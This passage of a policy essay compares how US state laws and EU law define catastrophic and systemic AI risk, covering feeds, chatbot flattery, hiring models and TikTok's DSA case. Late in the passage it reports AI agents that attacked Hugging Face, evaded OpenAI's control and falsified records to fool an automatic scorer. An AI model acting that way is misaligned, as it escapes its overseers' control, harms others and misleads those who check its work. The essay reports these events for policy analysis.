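Suppose a chatbot's bad dosing advice kills 60 patients in 60 towns over a year. California law probably wouldn't count this as a catastrophe, because the deaths happened separately. If all 60 patients died on the same morning, the deaths might count as a single incident, but bad medical advice still isn't on the law's list.

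California's threshold of 50 people is low. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harm to about 800 million people. California's definition is narrow because of the conditions attached to its threshold.

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

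These duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so a company can comply without studying whether its chatbot flatters people. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same definition, which doesn't count a fall in share prices as lost property. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

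Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well either law works. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, though California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028.

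Congress has not overridden either law, though members of both chambers have tried. A House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its wording, a duty of care might cover gradual harm that the state definitions leave out. Smith et al. expect the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, but think a federal standard could follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

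### What EU law means by systemic risk

Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), a risk from powerful general-purpose models can be systemic either because the models significantly affect the EU market "due to their reach" or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model. In finance, by contrast, systemic risk usually means the danger that linked failures will bring down the whole financial system.

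The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. According to the Act's explanatory text, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Its examples include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also discrimination and damage to democratic processes.

However, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. This excludes ordinary software that ranks a feed. A chatbot company could also argue that flattery isn't a systemic risk, because weak models flatter people too.

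The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign it must always assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, including those to public mental health, they follow a process to decide whether their model poses a systemic risk. The code therefore covers diffuse harm, but the company initially decides whether to examine it closely. Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four mandatory risks to flattery, but it refers to strategic attempts to distort what people believe or do, and a model's habitual flattery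 may not be strategic.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to diffuse harm because it regulates services according to their size. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess and take steps to reduce the systemic risks that their design and algorithms create. These risks include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, according to CyberInsider. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, that could be as much as $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*), or 12,000 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

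### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. It objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July, the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

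On 6 November, the Commission went further and challenged how TikTok ranks videos. Its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes "rabbit holes" in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Officials said this was the first time an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking, as Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*.

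Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, such as those showing what people eat in a day. Officials said such videos could seem harmless individually but do damage through repetition, especially to young and vulnerable users. A law that applied only to each video separately would not cover this harm.

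The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users say they want, rather than on signals such as how long they watch. That would replace the proxy objective, whereas Meta's settlement with American states left engagement ranking in place. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would forbid platforms from choosing what children see based only on engagement.

The case also shows how hard it is to check a company's assessment of accumulated harm. Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk report in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok rated the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" as a whole, at medium-high before its protective measures and medium after them. Its main protection is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but TikTok doesn't disclose in the report how many similar videos in a row it allows.

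TikTok supported the lower rating partly with data on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software that breaks up runs of videos deals with videos that TikTok allows, so, as Isola points out, the removal data can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok's proxy for safety left out the accumulated harm it was supposed to measure.

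The Commission's evidence is also hard to check, because officials have kept their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok rejects the November finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. The European Commission (2026) still called the finding preliminary in a roundup on 30 November.

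TikTok may hold better evidence. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. That group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't tell from his death alone whether the changes would have saved him. But if TikTok assigned people to the control group at random and recorded how users fared, it could estimate how much harm the changes prevented.

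### ChatGPT comes under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation. The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox that day, bringing the total to 28 services (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

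OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will then have to assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT and its algorithms, so a future update that makes ChatGPT flatter people could become a regulatory matter even if no single conversation is disastrous.

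According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*, the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers users' questions, including by searching the web. That description fits a question about train times better than a long conversation about someone's marriage, during which ChatGPT may not search the web at all. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT.

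### Four cases under four laws

This table applies the definitions to the kinds of harm described in earlier sections. California and New York share a column because they define catastrophic risk the same way.

| Case | California and New York: catastrophic? | AI Act: systemic? | DSA: systemic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed slightly worsens many teenagers' health | No. There is no single incident and no listed act | No. Ordinary ranking software isn't a general-purpose model | Yes, if the service has 45 million EU users |
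| A chatbot flatters its users | No. Flattery isn't a listed act | Possibly. Its reach is wide, but weak models flatter too | Probably, for a designated service such as ChatGPT |
| Many employers share a hiring model | No. There is no single incident and no listed act | Possibly, if it runs on a powerful general-purpose model | No, unless a designated service does the screening |
| Many agents attack a company | Only if the attack could be large enough | Yes, if the Act covers the model | No. The harm doesn't come from a platform's service |

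In the earlier example of the feed, a small shift in mood produced about 540,000 more cases of depression per 100 million people. If each case were a serious injury, the total would be more than 10,000 times California's threshold, but it still wouldn't count because the cases didn't come from a single incident.

SB 53 wouldn't cover the flattering chatbot, because flattery isn't one of the acts the law lists. It's less clear whether the chatbot would count as a single incident. The law doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI's April 2025 update was one incident that reached hundreds of millions of people. To cover chatbots or feeds, legislators would have to expand the list of acts as well as delete the words "single incident".

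A shared hiring model falls largely outside these laws. If ten employers wrongly reject a person, she loses wages she could have earned, which is hard to describe as damage to property. The AI Act's examples of systemic risk include discrimination, but a model can also shut people out for other reasons, such as an unusual job title. Separate rules in the Act will cover hiring software as a high-risk use, but they focus on individual systems, so they may miss people whom every employer rejects.

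The July attack on Hugging Face is the closest of the four to what American legislators had in mind. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and probably evaded OpenAI's control as well. But nobody died, and nothing in the published accounts suggests damage approaching $1 billion. The attack can still matter under SB 53 because catastrophic risk includes harm that has not happened yet. After July, OpenAI could hardly claim that a larger attack was unforeseeable, so its plan and its summaries of internal risks should address the possibility of a larger attack.

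It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack as a critical safety incident. An incident can qualify without death or injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The July agents were being tested on hacking rather than deception, but they falsified records mainly to fool an automatic scorer. OpenAI announced the attack within days, but reports to California are confidential, so the public can't check whether it filed one.

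The AI Act mentions cyberattacks and loss of control, so the risk is clearly systemic. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies offer in the EU, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### The case for counting one incident at a time

Violations of a single-incident rule are relatively easy to prove. Investigators can establish when an attack began, which model was involved and how many people were injured. Companies also know in advance what they must prevent, and an official who dislikes a chatbot's political answers can't easily use the rule to punish the company. These advantages matter more when penalties are large or a government can block a model.

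A rule that counts only single incidents gives companies no legal reason to look for harm that builds up slowly, and they may be the only ones with the data to find it. The rule also treats similar losses differently. If two faults each killed 60 people, the law might cover only the one that killed them all at once.

A society-wide rule avoids this problem but makes causation much harder to prove. Suppose a feed raises the share of teenagers with depression from 5% to 5.5%. Of every 11 depressed teenagers, 10 would have been ill anyway and one is ill because of the feed. Without evidence about their own case, none of the 11 could show that the feed probably caused their illness.

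The DSA partly avoids this difficulty by regulating what companies do about risk. The Commission can find that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk badly without proving that the feed made any particular teenager ill. This makes the law easier to enforce, but a company could write an excellent assessment while the harm continues. Another could pay a large fine over an effect that later turns out to be close to zero, which is a real possibility because reviews of research on social media disagree so much.

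Supporters of early action can appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty when delay could cause serious, irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to act on this basis against the risk that AI causes human extinction. Their argument is harder to apply to a feed, because its designers can change it quickly. It applies better to slow harm that a later correction can't undo, such as the loss of workers who know how to do a job without AI. Even then, regulators would need another way to decide which of many possible harms to address first.

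That list can become long. Uuk and colleagues screened 1,781 documents and used 86 of them to identify 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include loss of control, warfare, economic disruption, pollution, harm to animals, the creation of AI that can suffer, and lasting changes to human relationships. Another category, governance, covers the failure to regulate AI effectively, so a law that adopted the whole list might require developers to assess the risk that their own regulators would fail.

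The review presents the list as a description of the academic literature and doesn't judge how plausible each risk is. The list is also broader than the AI Act's definition, which is the review's stated basis. For example, large data centres can pollute regardless of what they run, so pollution isn't obviously specific to the capabilities of advanced models. Still, the review's finding that systemic risks tend to be cumulative rather than sudden, and rarely have a single source, is a good reason not to rely on single-incident rules alone.

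Legislators could also choose a rule between these two, which would count together all the deaths and serious injuries that one fault in one model causes within a year, wherever they happen. The 60 patients who followed the chatbot's advice would then count, provided the law also covered bad medical advice. Investigators could trace each death to a recorded conversation, so it would still be fairly easy to prove that the rule applied.

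It still wouldn't cover the feed, because nobody can tell which depressed teenagers would have been well without the feed. To detect that kind of harm, regulators need to compare large groups of people. Platforms already do this when they test new features. A law could require them to keep a small random group of consenting users on a less engaging version of the feed and publish how they fare compared with users on the regular version.
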